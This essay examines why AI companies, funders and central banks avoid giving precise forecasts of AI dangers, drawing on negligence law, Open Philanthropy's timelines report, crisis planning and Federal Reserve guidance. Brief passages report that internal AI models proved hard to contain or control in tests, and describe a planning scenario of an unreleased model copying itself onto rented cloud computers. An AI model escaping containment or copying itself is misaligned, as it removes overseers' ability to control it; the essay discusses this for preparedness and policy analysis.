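A forecast can also become evidence after an accident. Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

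B < P × L.

The cost-loss rule that weather forecasters use, under which a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected loss it would prevent, can also be used to assign blame. Suppose a company declines to spend $1 billion on a precaution that would have prevented a $100 billion disaster. If its staff had written only that the disaster "could" happen, its lawyers can argue that the probability seemed to be below 1%, which would make the precaution a bad investment. If the staff had written "10% by 2028", the expected loss was $10 billion, and the company has itself supplied the probability, which would otherwise be the most contested number in the case against it.

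Courts rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, and avoiding numbers does not make a company safe from liability. A court can hold it responsible for a danger it should have known about. The harm only has to be foreseeable in a general way, so a vague public warning may be enough to show that the company could have foreseen it. A company that made a forecast and acted on it has useful evidence that it took care. Fear of liability is therefore a better explanation for avoiding a precise forecast when the company does not intend to act on it.

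Nonprofit groups including Public Citizen have already tried to use AI executives' warnings against their companies. On 12 November they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' statements that AI could threaten humanity. Most such statements give no date. That did not prevent the lawsuit, but it may still help the companies in court, because an undated danger is a weaker argument for an immediate halt.

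Regulators can also demand private forecasts. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency sought documents about safety incidents and safeguards, CBS News reported, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. In such an inquiry, a private forecast is most damaging if it contradicts what the company told its customers. The company can reduce that risk by publishing the forecast or by never writing it down, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had done the latter.

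### Staff can supply the missing numbers

A company cannot fully control how precise its warnings are, because employees make their own. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10%, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). His statement has both a date and a probability, unlike any of the company statements in the table. Another Anthropic researcher had just resigned, warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*

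Such statements make it riskier for companies to be vague. Before the prospectus came out, the commentary site The State of AI argued that playing down the danger might expose Anthropic more than describing it, because a current employee had contradicted the milder account under his own name. But an official date would give worried staff something to organise around. If a company said that its models would become too dangerous to train in 2027, employees could ask then why training was continuing.

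In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) summarises their letter as describing the companies as "close to" full automation, which is no more precise than most of what the companies say. The employees were not using the letter to sell shares and had no obvious wish to play down the danger. People who want to raise the alarm may also choose vague wording, perhaps because 1,300 people can agree on it more easily.

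On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

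If the report is right, the public is discussing when certain dangers will arrive while some employees think they already work with those dangers. A dated forecast from either company could force it to say which view it shares. There is no direct evidence that this is why the companies avoid giving one.

Public hostility is another risk. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic's prospectus was expected to list it as a key risk to the business. A company that needs permission to build data centres is unlikely to win local support by announcing the year its product may become dangerous.

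### When a warning pays

Companies also have reasons to publish alarming dates. Investors may take a warning that a system could take over the internet as evidence that the product is powerful. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* reported that OpenAI announced its research targets on the same day it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise money. At the announcement, Pachocki also said that superintelligence was possibly less than a decade away.

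Anthropic presented its share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, and its founders told investors that they had started the company largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". The Associated Press reported that investors then bought about $81 billion of shares in the largest public offering on record. The warnings did not put them off, but nobody knows whether fewer would have bought if the prospectus had given a year. A reputation for candour probably also helps Anthropic hire researchers who are worried about AI.

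A company that puts an early date on a danger can also gain influence over how others respond to it. Within hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, largely agreed with it and promised to give independent evaluators similar access. Five days later, Anthropic proposed that the public and governments use its measurements to follow the pace of development.

A company that profits from a warning may still be sincere, and Anthropic has been consistently vocal about these risks. But the incentives affect which dates a company can publish at little risk to itself. Amodei's example came from an accident at a rival company. Anthropic acted alone in admitting outside evaluators, which did not reduce its training runs, while the slowdown he wanted would also bind its competitors. A promise to stop training by a given date, whatever competitors did, would have hurt Anthropic much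 more.

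## Funders and planners who may not need a date

Publishing a date causes trouble for charitable foundations too, although they should find it easier than companies or governments do because they have no shares to sell and no voters to face. A foundation that says it expects AI to transform the world by 2030 in effect tells applicants whose projects will finish in 2032 to apply elsewhere. Critics will also quote the date against the foundation if it turns out to be wrong. If 2030 passes without a transformation, they can ask why the foundation rushed its grants. If the transformation comes sooner, they can ask why it paid for slow academic work.

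Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, has had some of this trouble.

### A forecast without an institution's name

On 18 September 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted *Draft report on AI timelines* on the forum LessWrong. She forecast when someone would first be able to afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.

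Cotra estimated how much computation the training would need by comparing AI with biology in six ways. One comparison was with the computing a human brain does in a lifetime, and another was with all the computing animal brains did over evolution. She weighted each by how likely it was to be the cheapest route, giving 5% to the lifetime comparison and 10% to evolution, and kept 10% for the chance that none of the six would work. She then projected how fast better algorithms would reduce the requirement, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much a company or government would spend. This gave a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She thought the median could plausibly be as early as 2040 or as late as 2080, and that the chance would reach 10% between 2031 and 2036.

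All of this was specific, and Cotra also released the model so that readers could substitute their own assumptions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, recalled doing so and getting a median of about 2030.

But Cotra asked readers not to share the report widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its main graphs on Facebook or Twitter, because its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" and it might contain errors. She had written most of it before July and had not yet dealt with all the feedback. When a reader asked how this request fitted with posting the report on a public forum, she confirmed another reader's suggestion that she was worried about one-line summaries in places where virality counts for more than nuance. Rohin Shah left the graphs out of his newsletter summary. Cotra told Kokotajlo not to wait for a more official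 release, as she was prioritising other projects.

The risk of errors is a good reason to keep a draft's graphs off social media. The point about the institutional view concerns whose forecast it was rather than whether it was right. Specialists could see every detail, but nobody could fairly quote 2050 as the foundation's date.

People did so anyway. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that Open Philanthropy had let bad timelines control its funding, citing Cotra's median as the prime example. He was not a neutral critic, since he recalled staff telling him in person that her report represented the views that would decide his institute's chances of a grant. By then, her median looked too late. The 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten,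 credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom but calls a date in the 2050s no longer plausible.

A commenter with some inside knowledge replied to Yudkowsky that a median of about 30 years fairly summarised the organisation's view around 2020, but that it had not set out to promote that view. Its other reports had pointed to both earlier and later dates. Another commenter said that many staff had focused on scenarios in which AI came sooner, because they thought they could do more good there. If so, the median was a poor guide to the grants. A foundation whose best single guess is 2050 can still be right to spend most of its money preparing for AI to arrive in 2030.

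The one report of real secrecy comes from a commenter who remembered a 2018 talk hosted by about two people who worked closely with the foundation. The hosts took early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get into without also concluding that it was dangerous. That would count as strategic vagueness, though the motive was to avoid encouraging a race rather than to avoid blame. The account rests on one person's memory of an event they would not identify.

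### A billion dollars and no date

Kokotajlo suggested to Cotra that moving everyone's median AI timeline from 2050 to 2032 might not matter much, because people choose what to work on mainly for other reasons. She answered in an online question session, *AMA* (2021), that the difference was "a big deal" and would change Open Philanthropy's priorities.

Its spending since then suggests she was right. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. The head of this work explained that transformative AI might arrive "within the next few years" and that their own timelines had shortened. A team that started in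 2025 plans specifically for that possibility, while the foundation's other AI teams hedge across dates. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff say that shorter timelines led them to work more on filling gaps where they had received no good applications, and that they closed a call for proposals to make time for this.

The foundation hurried partly because of AI timelines, but also because it expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be large enough to use the money when it comes.

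"Within the next few years" is vague, but the foundation is hardly using it as an excuse for inaction, since its spending on AI has grown about sixfold in two years. The only thing it avoids is giving a number under its own name. The head of the programme wrote about "my own timelines", and in May the foundation published its deputy director's views as *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (2026). Staff may disagree, in which case a single number would misrepresent them, but the foundation could publish the spread of their estimates instead.

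Coefficient Giving's record on paying for forecasts is also mixed. In December 2025 it invited proposals for using AI to improve forecasting, but by 30 March 2026 it had closed its Forecasting Fund. According to the fund's page, Coefficient Giving still makes important forecasting grants through other programmes, including its AI programme, and its grantmakers often forecast the results of their own grants. After closing the fund, it renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts AI progress, with $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave over the previous four. It would be unlikely to spend so much on the data behind AI forecasts if it feared them.

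### Forecasts that answer nobody's question

Some forecasters think decision-makers ignore their work because it isn't built around the decisions they face, rather than out of fear. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* (2026) mainly criticizes forecasters for spending weeks defining a question and far less time finding out what anyone needs to decide. Its author, a former British Treasury official who led the department's economic response to the war in Ukraine, now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting. Senior officials often do not know which risks to look at. People who build AI forecasting tools, some of them inside government, told the author that users would rather have help finding the right questions than a probability.

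Even a relevant number may never reach a minister. If an official puts a raw percentage in a submission, the minister's private office or a senior colleague will probably send the submission back as too technical. The author worked with ministers who could not read a graph properly.

The author still values numbers, mainly because they expose disagreement. Two people in a policy meeting may discover they are 40 points apart when they have to write down a figure. With a gap that large, it matters little whether either forecast is two points more accurate than someone else's.

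The author also blames funders for putting tens of millions of dollars into platforms and reports that few officials read. A training team that serves 50,000 British officials was interested in forecasting workshops, but the author could not raise the money to run them. The author has a stake in this argument, since their organisation does the kind of work that would gain if funders agreed. The criticism is stronger when applied to forecasting's own enthusiasts. The author has seen organisations in effective altruism, the movement that did most to promote forecasting, neglect it in their own grants and plans, even though they have little to fear from a percentage and no private office to send it back.

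Two readers replied with counterexamples. One said that the movement's Animal Welfare Fund forecasts the outcomes of its grants. The other pointed out that a forecast of whether cultured meat will succeed could affect whether a charity should lobby for farm reforms.

A larger dispute followed *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold. The author estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and could not point to decisions it had clearly improved. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had informed very important decisions, including some by governments and AI companies, but that most of the evidence was confidential. The author answered that it is hard to persuade people that forecasting is useless when their jobs depend on it. Another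 reader said that without its examples about AI, the institute's defence would have almost nothing left.

That remark is almost favorable to AI timelines, because it means that forecasts have the best claim to be useful in AI. In *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?*, a commenter lists British ministerial teams, American officials and AI companies' safety teams among the users of forecasts. If these groups do use forecasts but won't let anyone say how, then the forecasts are not useless to them.

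### Preparing without predicting

Planners can avoid the question of dates by asking what they would need to be able to do if something happened tomorrow. Armed forces and emergency services call this capability-based planning, where "capability" means what a government can do rather than what an AI model can do.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, apply the method to AI, using the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Planners don't need to know what year this might happen to ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge and whether it could legally order the computers shut down.

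Some people object to planning for whichever danger looks most likely. Pandemic influenza topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19. Britain's main security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. It would exclude a forecast that AI will become dangerous in 2030, however precise, and officials who follow that rule couldn't use the forecast even if they wanted to.

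The method has three steps:

1. Planners collect varied scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They divided each into eight types using three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm.
2. They rate each government capability against each scenario. They ask whether it applies, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything could replace it, and then how well it would work and what harm it would do to others.
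3. They choose a rule for setting priorities. One rule favours whatever helps in the most scenarios without serious side effects. Another counts only what would stop the crisis.

In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under every rule except the one that counted only decisive measures. Mobilising institutions counted as decisive in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing AI systems already in use. The researchers treat these rankings as illustrative because they had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

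The method still involves some forecasting. Counting every scenario equally gives an outlandish one the same influence as a likely one, so choosing the scenarios partly takes the place of assigning them probabilities. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios in an earlier American exercise involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. They try to limit the problem by choosing the features in advance. They also found that governments would have to prepare most of the capabilities in advance to use them in time. A government that cannot prepare everything at once needs some idea of when it might need each capability to decide which ones can wait.

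### When the date changes the grant

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a foundation can make one grant to prepare for AI that helps novices build biological weapons, and that the danger will arrive in either 2028 or 2035. The figures for harm prevented are invented.

| Grant | Ready after | Harm prevented if 2028 | Harm prevented if 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy masks | 1 year | 50 | 50 |
| Design a better mask | 5 years | 0 | 40 |
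| Build a vaccine factory | 5 years | 0 | 80 |

If the foundation is choosing between buying masks and designing a better one, buying is the better choice in both years, so a timeline would not change its decision.

The choice between masks and the factory depends on the date. If q is the probability that the date is 2028, the factory prevents 80 × (1 − q) units of harm on average, while the masks prevent 50 whatever the date. The factory is better if q is below 37.5%. As with the cost-loss rule, the foundation only needs to know whether q is above or below the cut-off.

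A foundation that can afford both grants doesn't have to choose between them. This may be one reason Coefficient Giving can manage without an official date, since it says staff time limits it more than money does. But a date would still affect how to use that staff time.

The date matters most for how fast a foundation should spend its endowment. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Cotra discussed keeping billions of dollars until AI starts to speed up AI research dramatically, then spending it on AI systems to do safety work. A foundation that spends slowly will have too little in place if that happens in 2028, while one that spends everything now will have nothing left if it happens in 2035. Cotra suggested some ways to hedge, such as owning shares in chip companies, which should gain value if demand for AI rises sharply. She also favoured starting early on things that inevitably take years, such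 as the infrastructure for stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines.

The interviewer imagined a foundation hesitating for fear of "egg on our face" if it spent $10 billion on a false alarm. Cotra agreed that this could happen but said ordinary procedure would also cause delays. Grants at Open Philanthropy usually began with a fairly junior employee, who then had to persuade up to four layers of managers. An outsider might not be able to tell whether fear or procedure was holding up a decision.

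### Telling fear from uselessness

One way to tell them apart is to make the forecast more useful and see whether people want it more. Suppose the foundation agrees in advance to choose between the masks and the factory based on whether the chance of 2028 is above or below 37.5%. It is then offered a free forecast of that chance, from a forecaster of its own choosing. If it ignored earlier forecasts because they had no bearing on its decisions, it should accept this one. If it was afraid of being held to a forecast, it has more to fear from this one, because everyone knows what it ought to do with the answer. A foundation that accepts only if the number stays private is afraid of other people seeing the forecast, but not of seeing it itself.

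Coefficient Giving has not faced this test in public, but it has paid for forecasts and changed its grants in response to shorter timelines. It can evidently use a forecast, so there must be another reason it has not stated an official date, such as disagreement among its staff or a wish not to be held responsible for one.

The format of forecasts may keep officials from using them. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes a Swift Centre competition that tried to fix this by supplying forecasts for five AI scenarios and a four-page template like the papers that political leaders receive. The intended reader was an official with 15 minutes to read and 48 hours to make a recommendation. If officials ignore forecasts even in that form, something other than the format is putting them off.

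It is simpler to check whether the private office sends back percentages because they are too technical. "A 2% chance" is exactly as technical as "a 30% chance", so a researcher with access to the drafts could see whether the office removes reassuring numbers as often as alarming ones. If it does, ministers probably can't use percentages. If it tends to keep the reassuring ones, the office is objecting to what the numbers imply.

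## What central banks learned from secrecy and from numerical guidance

Central bankers have argued for about a century over how much to tell the public about what they expect. Montagu Norman, who ran the Bank of England from 1921 to 1944, reputedly took "Never explain, never excuse" as his personal motto, according to *Fed's Road Toward Greater Transparency* (2008). Later central bankers published dates, numerical conditions and forecasts of their own interest rates, and some came to regret it. In June 2026 the US Federal Reserve, or Fed, dropped its forward guidance, meaning its public statements about future interest rates.

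### A law student asks for the Fed's instructions

In March 1975 David Merrill, a law student at Georgetown University, asked the Fed for the records of two recent meetings of its policy committee. At each meeting the committee wrote a directive for its trading desk, with target ranges for growth in the money supply and for the overnight interest rate. It kept each directive secret during the month it applied, as Blackmun (1979) explains in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill*, the Supreme Court's opinion in the case that followed. The Fed refused Merrill's request, and he sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

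The lawsuit forced the Fed to defend its secrecy in detail for the first time. In *Monetary Mystique*, Goodfriend (1986) examined the defence and found most of it weak, although he worked for the Richmond Fed.

| The Fed's argument for secrecy | Goodfriend's reply |
|---|---|
| Big speculators would profit at the expense of small investors | Traders already pay experts to guess the Fed's plans, and publication would make the information cheap for everyone |
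| Markets would misread the directive | Markets react to guesses anyway, and the Fed could write more clearly |
| Sharper swings in interest rates could cost the government nearly $300 million a year in extra borrowing costs | Not knowing the Fed's plans makes government bonds riskier to hold, so secrecy probably raises those costs |
| People would treat the directive as a commitment | The Fed already follows a systematic procedure, and traders understand complicated conditional contracts |
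| The Fed could no longer change interest rates smoothly | It could fix the overnight rate openly and adjust it at its meetings |

Fed officials also contradicted each other. One feared that speculators would predict the trading desk's actions wrongly, while another feared that the whole market would move together because it knew the Fed's aims.

Goodfriend suspected that the Fed preferred secrecy partly to avoid accountability. If it published its plans, the public could more easily "check outcomes against intentions", and the committee would be less comfortable. He accepted that secrecy might protect the Fed from short-term political pressure, but noted that nobody could verify this while the secrecy lasted. Outsiders likewise can't verify the White House's security reasons for withholding its AI testing framework.

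Two courts sided with Merrill. In 1979 the Supreme Court sent the case back, ruling that the Fed could delay publication slightly if immediate release would do significant harm. A district judge then decided for the Fed in 1981, reasoning that the experts disagreed about economic theory and a court could not settle their dispute.

In May 1976, two months after the first ruling against it, the committee had meanwhile stopped keeping the detailed minutes it had kept since 1936. This was a simpler defence, since there would be no detailed minutes of later meetings for anyone to demand.

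The economist Lars Svensson later wrote, in *Monetary Mystique and the Fed's Path Toward Increased Transparency*, that Goodfriend had "completely demolished" the Fed's case for secrecy, yet the Fed took many years to open up. It did not start announcing rate changes on the day it made them until 1994. Its present chair, Kevin Warsh, wants the Fed to say less, but even he has not proposed going back to secret decisions.

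### Why a bank may want to be hard to read

A central bank can have a good reason of its own to be vague, even if the arguments it gives in public are poor. Alex Cukierman and Allan Meltzer described one in a 1986 model, which Goodfriend summarises from a draft. The central bank in their model dislikes inflation but gains when inflation is higher than people expected, because the surprise temporarily raises output and employment. Political pressure gradually changes how much the bank values such surprises. The public can't observe these changes and has no reason to believe the bank's announcements, so it watches how fast the money supply grows.

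Suppose money growth jumps by two percentage points. If the bank controls money growth perfectly, people know that its aims have changed and immediately expect more inflation. If half of the past variation came from accidents, they will attribute only about one point of the jump to a change in aims, so the bank can keep surprising them for longer. A sufficiently impatient bank would therefore choose imprecise control even if perfect control took no extra effort.

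Goodfriend doubted that this could justify secrecy in the public interest. If the bank wants what society wants, it has no clear reason to hide its aims. The model may fit an AI company better, though nobody seems to have tested this. Competition can shift the company's balance between speed and safety, and outsiders would notice the shift later if public measures were noisy.

The central bank in Stein (1989), *Cheap Talk and the Fed*, wants to communicate its aims but can't credibly announce them exactly, because it would gain by shifting people's expectations slightly away from the truth. It can credibly announce a range, for the same reason that a biased expert can use imprecise words in Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model. Haubrich (1995) contrasts this bank, which is trying to communicate, with a lazy worker hiding from the boss.

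A central bank may also make a forecast vague because people trust it too much. Gati and Handlan's *Reputation for Confidence* (2025) models a public that may misjudge how confident the bank is in its forecasts. If people think the bank is more confident than it is, they will overreact to an exact figure, so the bank deliberately gives an imprecise one. It is more precise when it is more confident, or when the public thinks it is less confident. Internal Fed documents and newspaper reports largely fitted this pattern, although the Fed adjusted less to its reputation than the model predicts. A leading AI company might similarly worry that investors and ministers would overreact to a precise forecast because they would take it as inside knowledge.

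Banks with these different motives can use identical wording, but they would respond differently if someone offered to audit their internal forecasts so that the public could believe exact figures. The bank in Stein's model would accept because it loses from being vague, while the bank in Cukierman and Meltzer's model would refuse because it gains from being misread.

### When an honest forecast does harm

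Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin argued in 2002 that an honest public forecast can make its audience's decisions worse. In their model, people want to be right but also want to match one another, as investors do when they buy what they expect others to buy. The weight they put on matching is r, a number between 0 and 1. Everyone sees the same public forecast, and each person also has some private information. The public information has precision α and the private information β, where precision is the inverse of the variance of the error.

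Someone who cared only about being right would give the public forecast a weight of α/(α + β). People who also want to match give it more, because they know that everyone else has seen it. Their weight is

α / (α + (1 − r)β).

Errors in the public forecast then affect everyone at once, while errors in their private information would have partly cancelled out. The table gives an example with r = 3/4 and private information with a precision of 10.

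| Precision of the public forecast | Weight it deserves | Weight people give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | – | – | 0.100 |
| 1 | 9% | 29% | 0.133 |
| 5 | 33% | 67% | 0.100 |
| 10 | 50% | 80% | 0.068 |

A poor public forecast makes people's decisions about a third worse than no forecast at all, though every one of them is using it sensibly. Making a public forecast slightly more precise does harm if r is above 1/2 and

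β/α > 1/((2r − 1)(1 − r)).

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that the condition is very hard to meet. Its right-hand side is smallest when r = 3/4, where it equals 8, so public information has to be at least eight times less precise than one person's private information before making public information more precise does any harm. Central banks spend far more on studying the economy than any single investor, and the Fed's forecasts have been more accurate than private ones. Svensson concluded that the model favours openness, although many people read it as an argument for secrecy.

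The factor of eight applies to improving a forecast that people already have. Publishing a first forecast where there was none does harm whenever α is less than (2r − 1)β. With r = 3/4, that means it does harm if it is less than half as precise as private information. Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions in their reply, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, but pointed out that this hurdle gets higher as people care more about matching. Svensson answered that some public information always exists already. That is certainly true of AI timelines, so one more official forecast is unlikely to do harm in this way unless it is much less precise than what its readers know privately, which may be the case for staff at AI companies but not for most officials.

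The model assumes that people's errors are independent, but AI forecasters often rely on the same few charts. Morris and colleagues gave an example in which a bank may do better to ignore one of its own sources because private forecasters already share that source's errors. Svensson thought that publication would still help under more sensible assumptions. But James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that the case against disclosure becomes considerably stronger once the bank can act on the economy as well as talk about it. A bank that has already used its information to set policy may have less need to share it.

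Central banks watch markets to learn about the economy. Morris and colleagues' most practical worry was that the better a central bank gets at steering market expectations, the more it sees "merely its own reflection" in them. A government that publishes an AI forecast and then surveys experts to check it could likewise mistake the forecast's influence on those experts for independent confirmation.

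### Dates and thresholds

By 2009 the Fed and the Bank of England had cut their interest rates almost to zero. They could still lower long-term rates by persuading investors that short-term rates would stay low for years, so what they said about the future became a main tool of policy.

In August 2011 the Fed said that economic conditions were likely to warrant very low rates "at least through mid-2013". Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026) describes this as a promise, but taken literally it was a forecast. For anyone deciding whether to invest, a forecast that the economy will need help for two years is bad news, while a promise to keep rates low for two years, even if the economy recovers sooner, is good news. Economists at the Chicago Fed later called such a forecast "Delphic", after the oracle, and such a promise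 "Odyssean", after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast.

The Fed pushed its date back to late 2014 and then to mid-2015, and each time investors had to guess whether the Fed had become more pessimistic about the economy or more willing to stimulate it. In December 2012 it replaced the date with a condition. It would keep its rate near zero at least while unemployment stayed above 6.5%, provided that it expected inflation of no more than 2.5% one to two years ahead and that long-term inflation expectations stayed stable. In August 2013 the Bank of England, under its new governor Mark Carney, said it would not raise its rate until unemployment had fallen to 7%, with exceptions for high expected inflation, unstable inflation expectations and threats to financial stability.

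| Guidance | Condition for raising rates | When officials expected to meet it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, December 2012 | Unemployment of 6.5% | About mid-2015 | Unemployment fell below 6.5% in April 2014, and the first rise came in December 2015 |
| Bank of England, August 2013 | Unemployment of 7% | About 2016 | Unemployment was 7.1% by November 2013, and the first rise came in November 2017 |
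| Fed, September 2020 | Maximum employment, and inflation at 2% and heading moderately higher | After 2023 | Inflation passed 2% in spring 2021, and the first rise came in March 2022 |

Both unemployment forecasts were badly wrong. The Bank of England had expected its threshold to be three years away, and it turned out to be a few months away. Neither bank broke its promise, because both had insisted that reaching the threshold would allow a rate rise but not require one. Still, investors had naturally treated the thresholds as a guide to when rates would rise, and both banks abandoned them before unemployment fell that far. The Bank of England switched in February 2014 to a broader judgement about spare capacity in the economy. The Fed dropped its threshold in March 2014, when unemployment was 6.7%.

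The unemployment rate had stopped measuring what officials cared about. American unemployment fell partly because people gave up looking for work, and British employers hired more people than expected because productivity was so weak. Neither economy was as healthy as its unemployment rate suggested. A test score used as a proxy for a dangerous AI capability could mislead in the same way.

The Bank of England also drew criticism when it gave vaguer guidance. In June 2014 Carney hinted that rates could rise sooner than markets expected, but they did not. A member of Parliament compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend".

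### A promise that outlasted its reasons

The Fed made a stronger promise in September 2020, during the pandemic. It said it would keep its rate near zero until the economy had reached maximum employment and inflation had risen to 2% and was on track to exceed it moderately for some time. At the time, most of its policymakers expected no rise before the end of 2023.

Inflation went far above 2% in 2021, but unemployment was still too high that summer to count as maximum employment. The Fed had also said it would wind down its bond purchases before raising rates, which added several months. When it began raising rates in March 2022, the latest figures showed consumer prices 7.9% higher than a year earlier. It had to raise its rate from near zero to above 5% in little more than a year. Michelle Bowman, one of its governors, said in October 2022 that the explicit guidance had helped keep policy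 too loose for too long.

The guidance was probably only part of the reason the Fed waited. Most Fed officials believed the inflation would pass, so they might have waited anyway. The Bank of England raised rates only three months before the Fed, and the European Central Bank waited until July 2022.

The inflation limit in the Fed's 2012 guidance, which the 2020 guidance left out, would not have released the Fed from its promise in September 2021. The limit was 2.5%, and it applied to the Fed's own forecasts. That month, the median Fed official still expected inflation of only 2.2% in 2022. An escape clause is of little use if the people it binds rely on the same mistaken forecast to decide whether it applies.

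The episode also shows that precise statements can make inaction easier to defend. The Fed had specified when it would not act, which gave officials a defensible reason to wait for most of 2021. An AI developer that promised to keep training until its model failed a particular safety test would have a similar excuse for not stopping sooner.

### Numbers without names

The Fed also publishes forecasts that are not commitments. Four times a year since 2012, its policymakers have each marked on a chart where they think its interest rate should be at the end of each of the next few years. The Fed publishes the marks, known as dots, without names.

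The Fed's dot plot of 17 June 2026 showed how divided officials were over interest rates, but it left out the chair's view. The Fed's rate was then between 3.50% and 3.75%. *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) reports that nine officials thought the rate would need to be higher by the end of the year, eight thought it could stay where it was and one wanted a cut. Warsh, who had become chair in May, was the nineteenth official and submitted nothing. The median therefore fell between a rise and no change, and his dot would have decided which of the two it showed.

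Anonymity lets officials record an unpopular number without having to defend it in public, and anonymous forecasts by AI companies are attractive partly for the same reason. But anonymity also means that nobody can check any one official's record. Fed policymakers admit that the chart doesn't connect an official's dot to the same official's forecasts for jobs and inflation, so a reader who sees two dots far apart can't tell whether the two officials disagree about the economy or about what to do.

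People also read more into the dots than officials intend. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), Warsh said that his colleagues had submitted them in pencil, with big erasers, and did not feel bound by them even for six days. He also called each forecast "modal", meaning that it was likelier than that official's other scenarios but not necessarily more likely than not. An outcome with a 30% chance can be modal if every alternative is less likely. People can misread AI timelines in the same way, since the year a forecaster considers most likely can come well before the year by which they see a 50% chance.

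The Bank of England has gone in nearly the opposite direction. After the inflation surge, it asked Ben Bernanke, who had led the Fed when it adopted its unemployment threshold, to review its forecasting. In his April 2024 report, Bernanke found that the Bank's recent errors were similar to those of other central banks, but he criticised its outdated software and models. He recommended replacing its fan charts, which showed the probability of different outcomes as shaded bands, with alternative scenarios. Scenarios can show how the Bank would respond to different events, but without probabilities, readers have to guess how likely each one is.

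Bernanke left the bigger step, publishing the committee's own forecast of interest rates, for later. In November 2025 the Bank of England began publishing a short, named statement from each committee member explaining their vote. At the time, it described the outlook for rates in words, saying they were likely to continue on "a gradual downward path". The public could hold a particular member to an argument, but usually not to a number. The Fed's chart gave numbers without names, so the public could not hold any particular member to them.

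### The Fed stops giving guidance

Warsh has moved the Fed back towards saying less. The committee cut its statement from 341 words to 130 in June, according to investingLive's *Warsh rewrites the Fed playbook as FOMC holds rates* (2026), and removed forward guidance. Warsh said some members thought guidance was wrong for the moment and others thought the Fed should not give it at all. A task force is reviewing the Fed's communications, including the dot plot and press conferences, and he hoped it would finish by the end of the year.

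His main argument resembles Morris and colleagues' warning about the mirror. He said that market prices are probably the most important information central bankers have, but that they are useless if they only reflect what the Fed has told investors. He also thinks guidance keeps policymakers on a path even after the data change, as arguably happened in 2021. *Market participants are learning to play the ball, not the referee* (Kitco News, July 2026) reported that he was pleased with how markets were adapting.

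Warsh also had a political reason for silence. President Trump chose him expecting lower rates, Saphir reports, while half of the officials who submitted dots wanted higher ones. Any projection from Warsh would have disappointed either the president or many of his colleagues. But he had criticised the projections long before he faced this conflict, so his silence is poor evidence of strategic vagueness.

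Saying less also makes the Fed harder to prove wrong. The blog post *The Dots Say What Warsh Would Not* (2026), from Bureaucracy Times, discusses Warsh's remark in September that the Fed can't control individual prices but can stop increases from spreading. If increases spread anyway, the Fed can say they would have spread further without its actions. The interest rate projections ("dots") from Warsh's colleagues pointed to more rate rises, and he again submitted no projections.

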